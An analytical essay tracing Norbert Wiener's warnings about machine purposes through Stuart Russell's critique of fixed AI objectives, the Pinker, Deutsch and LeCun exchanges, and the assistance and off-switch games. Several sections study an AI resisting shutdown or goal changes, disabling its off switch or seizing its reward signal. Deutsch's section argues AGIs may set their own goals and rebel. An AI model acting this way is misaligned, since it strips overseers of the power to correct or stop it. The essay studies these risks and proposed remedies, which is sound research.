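# Stuart Russell's "The Purpose Put into the Machine" and Norbert Wiener's warning about fixed objectives

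## Norbert Wiener's warning, 1950 to 1960

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Russell took the title of his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine" from a sentence in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The essay appeared in John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), an anthology of 25 essays on artificial intelligence. Brockman, a literary agent, built the project around Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), but contributors did not have to mention Wiener.

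Wiener's word "purpose" corresponds to what AI researchers now call an objective, which is what people build or train a machine to achieve. They may state it as a goal to reach, such as a destination for a self-driving car; as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is; or as a reward, a score the machine receives as it goes along. To optimize is to look for the actions that make this number as high as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over all outcomes *s*. This procedure does not check whether U measures what people care about.

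### The book of 1950

In the book, Wiener worried most about what people would do with machines. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed Wiener's earlier *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that one person or a small group would use machines to tighten their hold on everybody else. He extended this concern to bureaus, armies and corporations. He considered an organization that uses its members as "cogs and levers and rods" to be a machine already, even though its parts are people.

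Russell grants all this at the start of his chapter, *The Purpose Put into the Machine* (2019), and then turns to two passages in which Wiener looked further ahead. Both stand in the closing pages of the tenth chapter of Wiener's book. (Russell dates them to 1950. Wiener reworked the book heavily for its second edition in 1954, which is the text that later reprints carry, so some of the wording may be four years younger.)

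In one passage, Wiener complains that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he means the ability to decide what one's purposes should be. He tells of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but cared about the mechanism and hardly at all about the music. Wiener says fairy tales teach children what this engineer had missed. They teach that a djinnee in a bottle is better left there, that a fisherman who asks heaven for too many favours on his wife's behalf ends up where he began, and that if you have three wishes, "you must be very careful what you wish for". Wiener had already drawn this moral in 1949, in an essay for the *New York Times* that the paper did not run at the time. He wrote that machines will do what we actually ask and "not what we ought to ask". The line appears in the draft excerpted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet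 the original alarmist*.

The other passage is about learning, and Russell's quotation blurs Wiener's distinction between decision-making machines that can learn and those that cannot. Wiener compares a machine that cannot learn to the Monkey's Paw, the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's tale that grants wishes to the letter. Such a machine is completely literal-minded, and "Woe to us", he writes, if we let it decide our conduct without first examining the laws of its action and finding its principles acceptable. He likens a machine that learns to the djinnee, and warns that it will "in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided, or even in a way that we could accept.

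Russell quotes both sentences but replaces Wiener's "it" with "[the machine]", so the cry of woe seems to cover all machines, though Wiener aimed it at literal-minded ones, which cannot learn. Inspecting those machines in advance can work, at least in principle, because their rules stay as the designer wrote them, whereas a learning machine's rules may have changed by the time anyone relies on it. Russell's substitution does little to change Wiener's conclusion, since Wiener goes on to condemn anyone who puts responsibility on a machine "whether it can learn or not". But Wiener had two separate failures in mind, one in which a machine follows a badly chosen instruction exactly and another in which a machine learns to make choices its makers would not have made.

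Wiener did see a partial safeguard for machines that learn. A few pages earlier, writing about chess, he points out that a builder can fix some features of a machine's behaviour as constraints and leave others open to learning. A machine with the rules of chess built in as constraints can keep learning tactics and still play chess, but without those constraints it may change "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

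### The article of 1960

Wiener's tone was calmer for a while after that. In a 1952 paper, he attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had any independent will. Arthur Samuel (1981) later noted this with approval in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel, an IBM researcher, wrote a program that learned to play checkers, and Russell says this program prompted Wiener to write again. Wiener presented the new argument in a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May.

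In the lecture, Wiener argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He allowed that, in principle, we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build, but said that this understanding may come too late to be useful. Machines already worked much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so their makers might not understand how a machine had done a job until long after it had finished. People would still be free to criticize the machine, but too late for the criticism to matter. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

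Checkers supplied the evidence. The simplest game-playing program of the time gave numerical weights to a few features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and combined them into a score along the lines of

score = *w*₁ × (pieces ahead) + *w*₂ × (mobility) + …

The machine then played whichever legal move scored highest. Because the weights never changed, an opponent could learn the machine's habits and trap it. A learning program periodically stops, reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and uses them in later play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reports, such programs clearly beat their programmer, although they remained clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that they had escaped their maker's "completely effective control", since the maker had chosen neither their tactics nor the weights behind them.

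The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls Samuel's checkers program a milestone, but says it was never as good as it was made out to be and that its reputation wrongly convinced researchers that checkers was a solved game. This does not undermine Wiener's argument, which requires only that a program outplay its own programmer.

The checkers program could not revise the definition of winning, which came from the rules of the game. Those rules fully define success in checkers, but in Wiener's next example the rules might not match the real aim. He thought it quite likely that someone would put a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. The machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons would in any case change too much in the meantime for the old lessons to hold. It would therefore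 have to train on a war game, as staff officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules for victory in that game. If those rules did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine, though working correctly, would more than likely find a policy that won "on points" at the cost of everything else, including national survival.

Wiener then turns to slavery, which he considers both cruel and self-contradictory. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but also subservient. Wiener argues that these two qualities conflict, and supposes that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have ended up directing their masters. He expects the same of machines as they grow more capable, and cites Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines coming to dominate mankind. This is the most speculative step in the article. The analogy holds only if capable machines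 come to have aims that conflict with their orders, and Wiener does not show how that would happen.

Wiener explains why a means of stopping the machine is not enough. Human action, he says, depends on feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he has lost the sense of where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator can be able to halt the machine but unaware that it is time to do so. Learning makes this worse, because when a machine works out its own policy, its designer lacks a working understanding of many of the stages by which it reached its conclusions.

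The article gives two illustrations. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have shut the plant on any day of those six months. Nothing in the factory example is clever or fast, which makes it the plainest case in the article and perhaps the most useful.

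Wiener adds two more tales that he thinks rest on the same idea, that magic is literal-minded. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for £200 and receives that sum from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. The other tale, of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, fits less well, because the genie has vowed to destroy the man who frees it and does not carry out a wish too literally. It fits better in the book, where Wiener had used it for the learning machine, whose decisions nobody can count on. The article does not mention King Midas, whom Russell would later use to name the problem. Russell had placed Midas beside Wiener's fables by the time of *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), which lists the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas as one old story about getting what you ask for.

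### The warning and Russell's ellipsis

In the sentence that made the article famous, Wiener supposes that we use a machine to achieve our purposes and cannot efficiently interfere with it "once we have started it", because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. He says we had better be quite sure, then, that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

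Russell keeps the opening of Wiener's warning through "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", then uses an ellipsis to skip to "we had better be quite sure" and ends the quotation at the purpose we really desire. The ellipsis omits the words about starting the machine and the clause about speed, irrevocability and missing data. Russell's earlier piece in Time, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, makes the same cut and also changes "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively".

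The short form of the warning keeps the condition but omits the reason it might hold. This makes our inability to interfere look like a fixed property of the machine. In the full form, the trouble comes from a mismatch between machine and operator, which people can address by slowing the machine down, making its steps reversible, or arranging to learn sooner what it is doing. Wiener discusses this mismatch in the next part of the article, "Time Scales", where he writes that trouble arises whenever two controllers act together at very different speeds, whichever is faster. In his second case, the human is the faster one. He argues that science moves so slowly, with fifty years counting as a day, that a single scientist sees only a small part of where it is going, and so has no right to assume that rushing to use each new power is for the best.

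The full sentence therefore implies two safeguards, getting the purpose right and keeping the power to interfere. Wiener's examples show that interfering requires a means of stopping the machine, information about when to use it, and enough time before the damage is permanent. The apprentice had no charm to stop the broom, the factory owner could have stopped the line but did not know that he should, and the driver may see the wall but have no time left to brake. People can correct a wrong purpose as long as they have all three. If they lack any of them, the outcome depends on the purpose being right, and the article offers no method for ensuring that beyond a closing appeal to use our imagination to the full.

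The ellipsis makes the quotation somewhat unfair to Wiener, but the shortened version is easier to defend as an account of his whole article, because speed is not the only reason he gives for losing control. In the passage on slavery, he also argues that a sufficiently intelligent servant stops obeying. Slowing such a servant down would not obviously help. Russell's own worry is closer to this second reason. He expects a very capable machine to resist interference, a possibility that he and his colleagues later studied in a small mathematical model called the off-switch game.

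Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that it has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. This is an objection to the examples of the slave and the hostile genie, but not to those of the bottle factory and the war game, where the disaster follows from what the programmer put in. A policy that wins the war game on points but loses the country is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense.

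Two decades later, Samuel judged that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. This is reasonable about the computers of 1981, but it does not refute Wiener's warning, which applied to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with. People could still intervene in the work of most computers in 1981. When a clerk checked the payroll before the cheques went out, for example, a wrong instruction to the machine wasted only an afternoon.

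## Russell's 2019 case against fixed objectives, and the first replies

In his chapter for Brockman's anthology, Russell turns Wiener's warning into a criticism of his own field. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers mostly took intelligence to be logical reasoning, so a program received a goal and worked out a plan that was certain to reach it. They later settled on the rational agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximize its expected utility. Under both views, as Russell notes in *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, somebody outside the machine supplies the objective. Researchers study how to achieve objectives and have little to say about how to choose them. (Quotations from the chapter follow a pre-publication manuscript, so the printed wording may differ slightly.)

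AI researchers have generally regarded this as a virtue. A general-purpose system should accept any purpose, just as a self-driving car should accept any destination. But part of the car's purpose is never stated as an explicit objective. Engineers build pedestrian avoidance into the steering algorithms, and Russell writes that no existing car "knows" that pedestrians want it to miss them. Economists, statisticians and control theorists also take their objectives as given. In a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Russell traced the habit to Aristotle, who held that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. By then he was calling the fixed-objective model the "standard model" of AI, and he accepted some responsibility for it because the first three editions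 of his textbook had taught it.

Russell calls the resulting danger the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and discovered too late that it included his food and drink. Putting in the right purpose is called value alignment, and Russell imagines two ways it could fail. An AI system told to cure cancer as fast as possible might experiment on the entire human population. Another, told to de-acidify the oceans, might use up all the oxygen in the atmosphere. The first system would harm people as a means to its goal and the second as a side effect, but both objectives omit something people care about far more than the task.

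### Variables the objective leaves out

Russell attributes both disasters to a general feature of optimization. A system may set any variable missing from its objective to an extreme value if doing so raises its score. He was more exact in 2014, when he wrote that this will "often" happen if the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables the system controls.

Suppose, for example, that people value two things, in amounts *x* and *y*, and the true value to them is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Both draw on the same resources, so *x* + *y* = 100, and the designer rewards the machine for *x* alone.

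| *x* (the reward) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

The machine makes no mistake at any point, and its reward rises all the way down the table. Up to *x* = 50, true value rises too, so anyone checking on the machine then would conclude that the objective was a good one. After that, the loss from reducing *y* outweighs the gain from each added unit of *x*. At *x* = 90, people are back where they started, and their losses grow without limit as *y* approaches zero.

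The harm depends, though, on how true value is calculated and how far *y* can fall. If true value were simply *x* + *y*, shifting resources from one to the other would not reduce it. If something prevented *y* from falling below 20, the machine would have to stop at *x* = 80, where true value is 7.38, still higher than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such harm is certain. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A robot indefinitely improves the world as measured by a proxy objective that covers only some of these attributes. They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This is Russell's claim about extreme values, but they note that such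 a state need not be bad.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. The first is that, for every *u*, the set of achievable states with true utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Without compactness, the guarantee fails. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure compactness, provided the benefit from each attribute, per unit of resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The logarithms in the example behave this way.

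Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. True utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The theorem therefore supports Russell's diagnosis, but only for an objective that nobody changes. The second half of the paper lets the person check the world at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. In the two-variable example, the person could reward *x* until it reached 50 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps rewarding whatever matters most at the moment can secure steady improvement, as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes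 the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't hinder the person from changing its objective. If the robot can be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of *y* for a little more *x*, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

### Why a machine might resist

Russell then argues that this remedy may fail. Following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he writes that intelligent entities "must act to preserve their own existence". They need no survival instinct, because a dead machine cannot achieve its objective. A superintelligent machine, one that makes better decisions than people in every area, would therefore disable its off switch. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power, but Russell fears that a machine's motivation to preserve itself "may be insuperable". The excerpt on Brockman's page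 for the printed book includes the same phrase.

Omohundro (2007) himself makes a weaker claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he calls these drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should acquire resources that improve its play and resist any change of goal that would mean less chess. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems. He also sees no evidence that designing goals aligned with human values is extremely hard, but warns that simple proposals tend to recreate the same incentives in a more complicated form.

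Russell's "must" is therefore too strong. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay with much of the same text, he says only that intelligent entities "will tend to" preserve themselves, which is closer to what the argument supports. The tendency to resist a change of goal is the more serious one for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, because a person cannot keep correcting the proxy if the machine prevents it.

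### The objections Russell answers

Under the heading "1001 Reasons to Pay No Attention", Russell replies to seven objections, mostly from AI researchers. One is that we can just switch the machine off. Russell answers that a superintelligent entity would have thought of that, and compares the objection to saying that nobody need fear losing to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because one only has to make the right moves. This is a good reply if the machine can out-plan its operators, but it gives no reason to doubt the off switch on a weaker machine.

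Others say that it is too soon to worry. Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes to develop as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2067, he argues, nobody would propose waiting. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks a better comparison is planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His argument does not rely on an early date, and in the 2020 conversation he expected superintelligent AI later than most experts did. He said he was reasonably confident of it only by the end of the century.

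The most important objection for what follows is that any machine intelligent enough to cause serious trouble would be intelligent enough to have good objectives. Russell cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that nobody can discover the goal of checkmate by looking at a chessboard and pieces, because the same set can be used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, or for games not yet invented. In the same way, a machine cannot work out what to aim for from facts about the world, however many it knows. He adds that a planet covered in paper clips would be a tragedy for people but very good for an iron-eating bacterium.

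### Pinker's charge that the stories refute themselves

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in the same anthology, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker calls the Midas stories "self-refuting". He argues that they assume people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI able to work out how to rewire brains would misunderstand what its makers asked for. He regards balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intent as part of intelligence.

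Russell's chessboard answer meets the charge about the AI as long as the machine has a fixed objective. In the example with *x* and *y*, the machine could fully understand that people value both and still push *x* to 99, since only *x* earns reward. Pinker himself separates understanding from wanting earlier in his chapter, when he argues that intelligent machines need not seek domination and writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He cannot easily rely on that distinction there and then assume that an intelligent machine will care what people meant.

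The answer is weaker if the machine's objective is to do what the speaker means. In that case, better understanding does make the machine safer, and Pinker is right that capable machines need not be literal-minded. But somebody still has to give the machine that objective, and the machine does not acquire it just by being good at interpreting people.

Pinker also argued that engineers test what they build, a point the chessboard doesn't address. Russell replied in 2020 that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a flaw in the multiplication circuit. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found it. Testing a very powerful AI system would be harder, because the tester would need to know what the system would do to the world as well as whether its calculations were correct. The two-variable example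 adds a more ordinary problem, since every test up to *x* = 50 gives good results.

This does not show that gradual deployment would fail. Someone who kept measuring true value would see it start to fall after 50 and would have until 90 to act before people were worse off than at the start. Pinker has this kind of engineering in mind, in which people develop a technology in increments and constantly adjust it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design can fail, and that he was doing that.

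Pinker also objected that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, whereas even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell called the distinction a "red herring". He argued that any number of goals together amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave things out. For example, lists of human values do not mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. The logic is convincing, but it does not show how much harm the omissions would do. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall.

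Pinker objected to Omohundro's argument by observing that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. Omohundro's argument does not apply to the phone, because the phone does not plan. The bee, by Pinker's own account, dies for the survival of the colony, which fits Omohundro's reasoning quite well because self-preservation is useful only while it serves the goal.

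Russell and Pinker disagreed less about the likely outcome than about the argument. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense.

### Deutsch's alternative

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who also contributed to the anthology, rejects fixed objectives too but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as people do and create new explanations. Programmers have improved chess engines by confining their search more and more to moves likely to lead to checkmate. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that this is the wrong approach for an AGI, which could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position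 or to invent a different game. He sees objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinking program creates and revises as it goes along.

He therefore wants such programs to choose their own objectives. He thinks it would be wrong to build an AGI with a compulsion to play chess, just as it would be wrong to bring up a child to be mentally unable to decide how to live, and that the AGI would be entitled to rebel. He expects safety to come from giving AGIs full human rights and membership in an open society. He also doubts that a mind with one obsession would be as formidable as Russell fears, because restricting creativity to one goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

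In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell had already answered the proposal to let machines choose their own goals. He argued that a machine needs criteria for choosing its goals, and that those criteria are objectives too, so the problem of getting objectives right returns. "We need to steer straight," he wrote, "not remove the steering wheel." Deutsch could reply that an AGI would revise its criteria as well, as people do when they grow up. That explains how its objectives would change but gives little assurance that people could live with the changes. Deutsch concedes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and accepts the risk. Russell does not accept it, and told Pinker that he wanted people to keep power over AI forever, however capable it became. Deutsch would presumably call that slavery if the AI were a person.

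### The exchange with LeCun

In October 2019, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, posted a link there to an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell joined the comments, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion.

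Russell described a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of the person switching the robot off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they may retaliate, and LeCun said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would leave out safeguard terms. Both objections amount to adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*.

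Russell's arithmetic is correct for the problem he set, but his opponents mostly disputed whether real machines would face one like it. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* later faulted both sides for not asking how likely it is that seeking power would be a machine's best strategy. A safeguard also has to cover every way a machine could reach the same end. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that this should be avoided too.

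LeCun's better argument was that people can correct objectives. He wrote that parents and lawmakers have always had to do this for children and corporations, and that it should be easier with machines because engineers can modify their objectives directly. His example was that Facebook had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because click-through was the wrong objective, so a company had put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. When he retold the story to Pinker in 2020, he said LeCun himself had admitted that the objective was incorrect. In the reproduced exchange, however, Russell gives that explanation, and LeCun calls the episode "unremarkable" because measures are taken when bad side effects emerge.

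The Facebook case supports both sides. It undercuts Pinker's and LeCun's assumption that only fools would deploy a bad objective, since competent engineers did so at very large scale. But the company also replaced the objective, much as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does, and the recommendation system did nothing to stop it. Russell replied that the replacement was presumably another fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximizes profit and that outsiders cannot switch off.

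Towards the end, LeCun proposed as common ground that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He said the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective, that nobody could modify, and that was powerful enough to threaten human existence. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, agreed that people have more control over machines than over one another. But he worried that as companies and AI systems gain power, they can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, while each mistake does more harm and leaves people less time to react.

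## Machines uncertain about human preferences: from the chapter to Human Compatible

LeCun's plan to update objectives whenever bad effects appear depends on people noticing those effects in time. Russell wants a design that stays safe however capable the machine becomes. In the last part of *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, he proposes that researchers define a formal problem, F, and build machines to solve it. They must choose F so that people are sure to be happy with the result "no matter how perfectly a system solves F". The guarantee has to cover the perfect solution because more capable machines come closer to it. Midas's wish fails this test because a machine that granted it more efficiently would starve him sooner. Russell calls AI that solves a suitable F provably beneficial.

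One natural candidate for F has a person score the machine's behaviour at regular intervals, and the machine maximizes the expected total score. Suppose the person awards up to 10 points a day and a well-behaved machine averages 8. A machine that took control of the person could get 10 every day, so taking control is the optimal solution. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a rat that pressed the lever without stopping to eat or drink until it collapsed. He adds that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was rewarded for winning but could not take control of its reward, because it could only place stones and had no information about the computer that kept score.

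In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell attributes the fault to treating the score as the reward itself. He treats it instead as evidence about what the person wants. Someone who awards 8 points indicates that the day went fairly well. A machine that uses scores as evidence gains nothing by forcing a 10, because a forced score carries no information.

Russell's own F is for a machine to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives as far as possible, while starting out uncertain what those preferences are. He assumes that a person with enough time and unlimited visual aids could compare two complete future lives and say which they preferred, or that they didn't mind. A machine cannot observe these preferences directly, but every choice people have ever made is evidence about them. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that such a robot would have pointed out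 to Midas that he didn't really want everything turned to gold, maybe just a few objects of his choosing.

He writes that this formulation "sidesteps Wiener's problem", since nobody has to list everything people care about. But people still put a purpose into the machine. In the earlier essay, Russell gives the robot a "fixed objective", to maximize the human's reward, and the machine has to learn the details of that objective from people. Wiener's demand that we be quite sure of the purpose therefore still applies, but to F, which is much shorter than a list of human values.

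### The paper-clip game

Russell makes F precise with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he later calls an assistance game. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's behaviour the reward they seem to be pursuing. Pieter Abbeel, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, used it to make model helicopters perform loops and spirals even better than the human expert did.

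This has two drawbacks for a household robot. If the robot adopted the reward it inferred from watching someone make coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. It would also assume the person was always just doing the task, when they might sometimes be teaching, as a surgeon does when explaining each step to a student and pointing out mistakes to avoid. CIRL therefore treats the situation as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

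In the chapter's example, Harriet collects paper clips and staples. If she has *p* paper clips and *s* staples, their value to her is

θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a paper clip and 1 − θ that of a staple. Harriet's θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Robby, the robot, starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet first makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each as a demonstration, and Robby then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

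If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But Robby would infer from this that she probably likes staples much more than paper clips, and would make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robby makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she does better by hiding her slight preference for staples.

We can find out when this is true by adding the value of the demonstration items to the value of what Robby makes, as Russell (2019) does for θ = 0.49 in the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*.

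| Harriet makes | Robby makes | Total value to Harriet | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paper clips | 90 paper clips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better than making two paper clips when 92θ is less than 51, or θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It is better than making two staples when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, or θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). Harriet should therefore make one of each when θ is between those two values.

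Robby's responses are also the best available. When Harriet makes one of each, θ averages 0.5 over the range her choice implies, so 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 of either item is worth only 45. When she makes two staples, θ is below 0.446 and averages 0.223, so 90 staples are worth about 70 in expectation. The two strategies form an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Robby never learns θ exactly, but it learns enough to act almost as well as if it had.

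This works only if each player knows how the other reasons. If Harriet doesn't realize that Robby is watching, she makes two staples and ends up with 90 more. Robby has to interpret her demonstration as a message. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the solution above the only equilibrium, but a backwards code also satisfies his definition. If Robby responded to two paper clips by making staples, and Harriet knew this, she would make paper clips whenever she strongly preferred staples, and neither would gain by changing alone. However, they could use different codes. If Harriet had θ = 0.1 and made two staples, a Robby using the backwards code would make 90 paper clips, worth 9 to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81.

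### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth author (2016) use the same framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to ask when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan but does not know the plan's value to the person, *U*. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

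In *Human Compatible*, the plan is to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. Robby's belief about *U* is uniform from −40 to +60, so acting at once is worth 10 on average. If Robby waits and Harriet is rational, she approves the booking only when *U* is positive. That has a probability of 60 percent, and *U* then averages 30. Otherwise she switches Robby off, which is worth 0. The value of waiting is

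0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Waiting is worth 8 more than acting because it avoids a 40 percent chance of a bad booking, which would lose 20 on average. In Russell's coffee example from the debate with LeCun, the robot only lost its reward when it was switched off. Here the robot also learns from being switched off that its plan was bad.

The same calculation shows why AI researchers could neglect uncertainty about objectives for so long. In an ordinary decision problem, a designer can replace an uncertain reward with its average and the best action stays the same. A machine that replaced Robby's belief with the average of 10 would book the hotel without waiting for Harriet's answer. This shortcut fails when the machine can learn more about the reward before it acts, as Robby does from Harriet's answer.

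Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a rational human. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is the smaller of two quantities:

- P(*U* > 0) × the average gain when *U* is positive
- P(*U* < 0) × the average loss when *U* is negative

In the hotel example these are 18 and 8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive as long as the robot thinks *U* could have either sign. Once the robot is sure of the sign, one of the quantities is zero and the gain disappears. If *U* were uniform from +10 to +60, for example, acting and waiting would both be worth 35, and Robby would learn nothing useful from Harriet's approval.

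Real people make mistakes. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. She then approves good bookings with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

(1 − *e*) × 18 − *e* × 8 = 18 − 26*e*

Waiting is worth more than the 10 from acting at once only while *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. At *e* = 0.5 her decision is random, and waiting is worth 5. If Robby is already sure that *U* lies between 10 and 60, waiting is worth 35(1 − *e*), so any chance of error makes bypassing her the better choice.

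In the paper's gentler model, people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person approves the plan is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10 and the same hotel, Harriet errs about 14 percent of the time, and waiting is worth about 16.5. If she erred just as often but regardless of the stakes, waiting would be worth only 14.4. So how much the robot should defer depends on which mistakes people make as well as how many.

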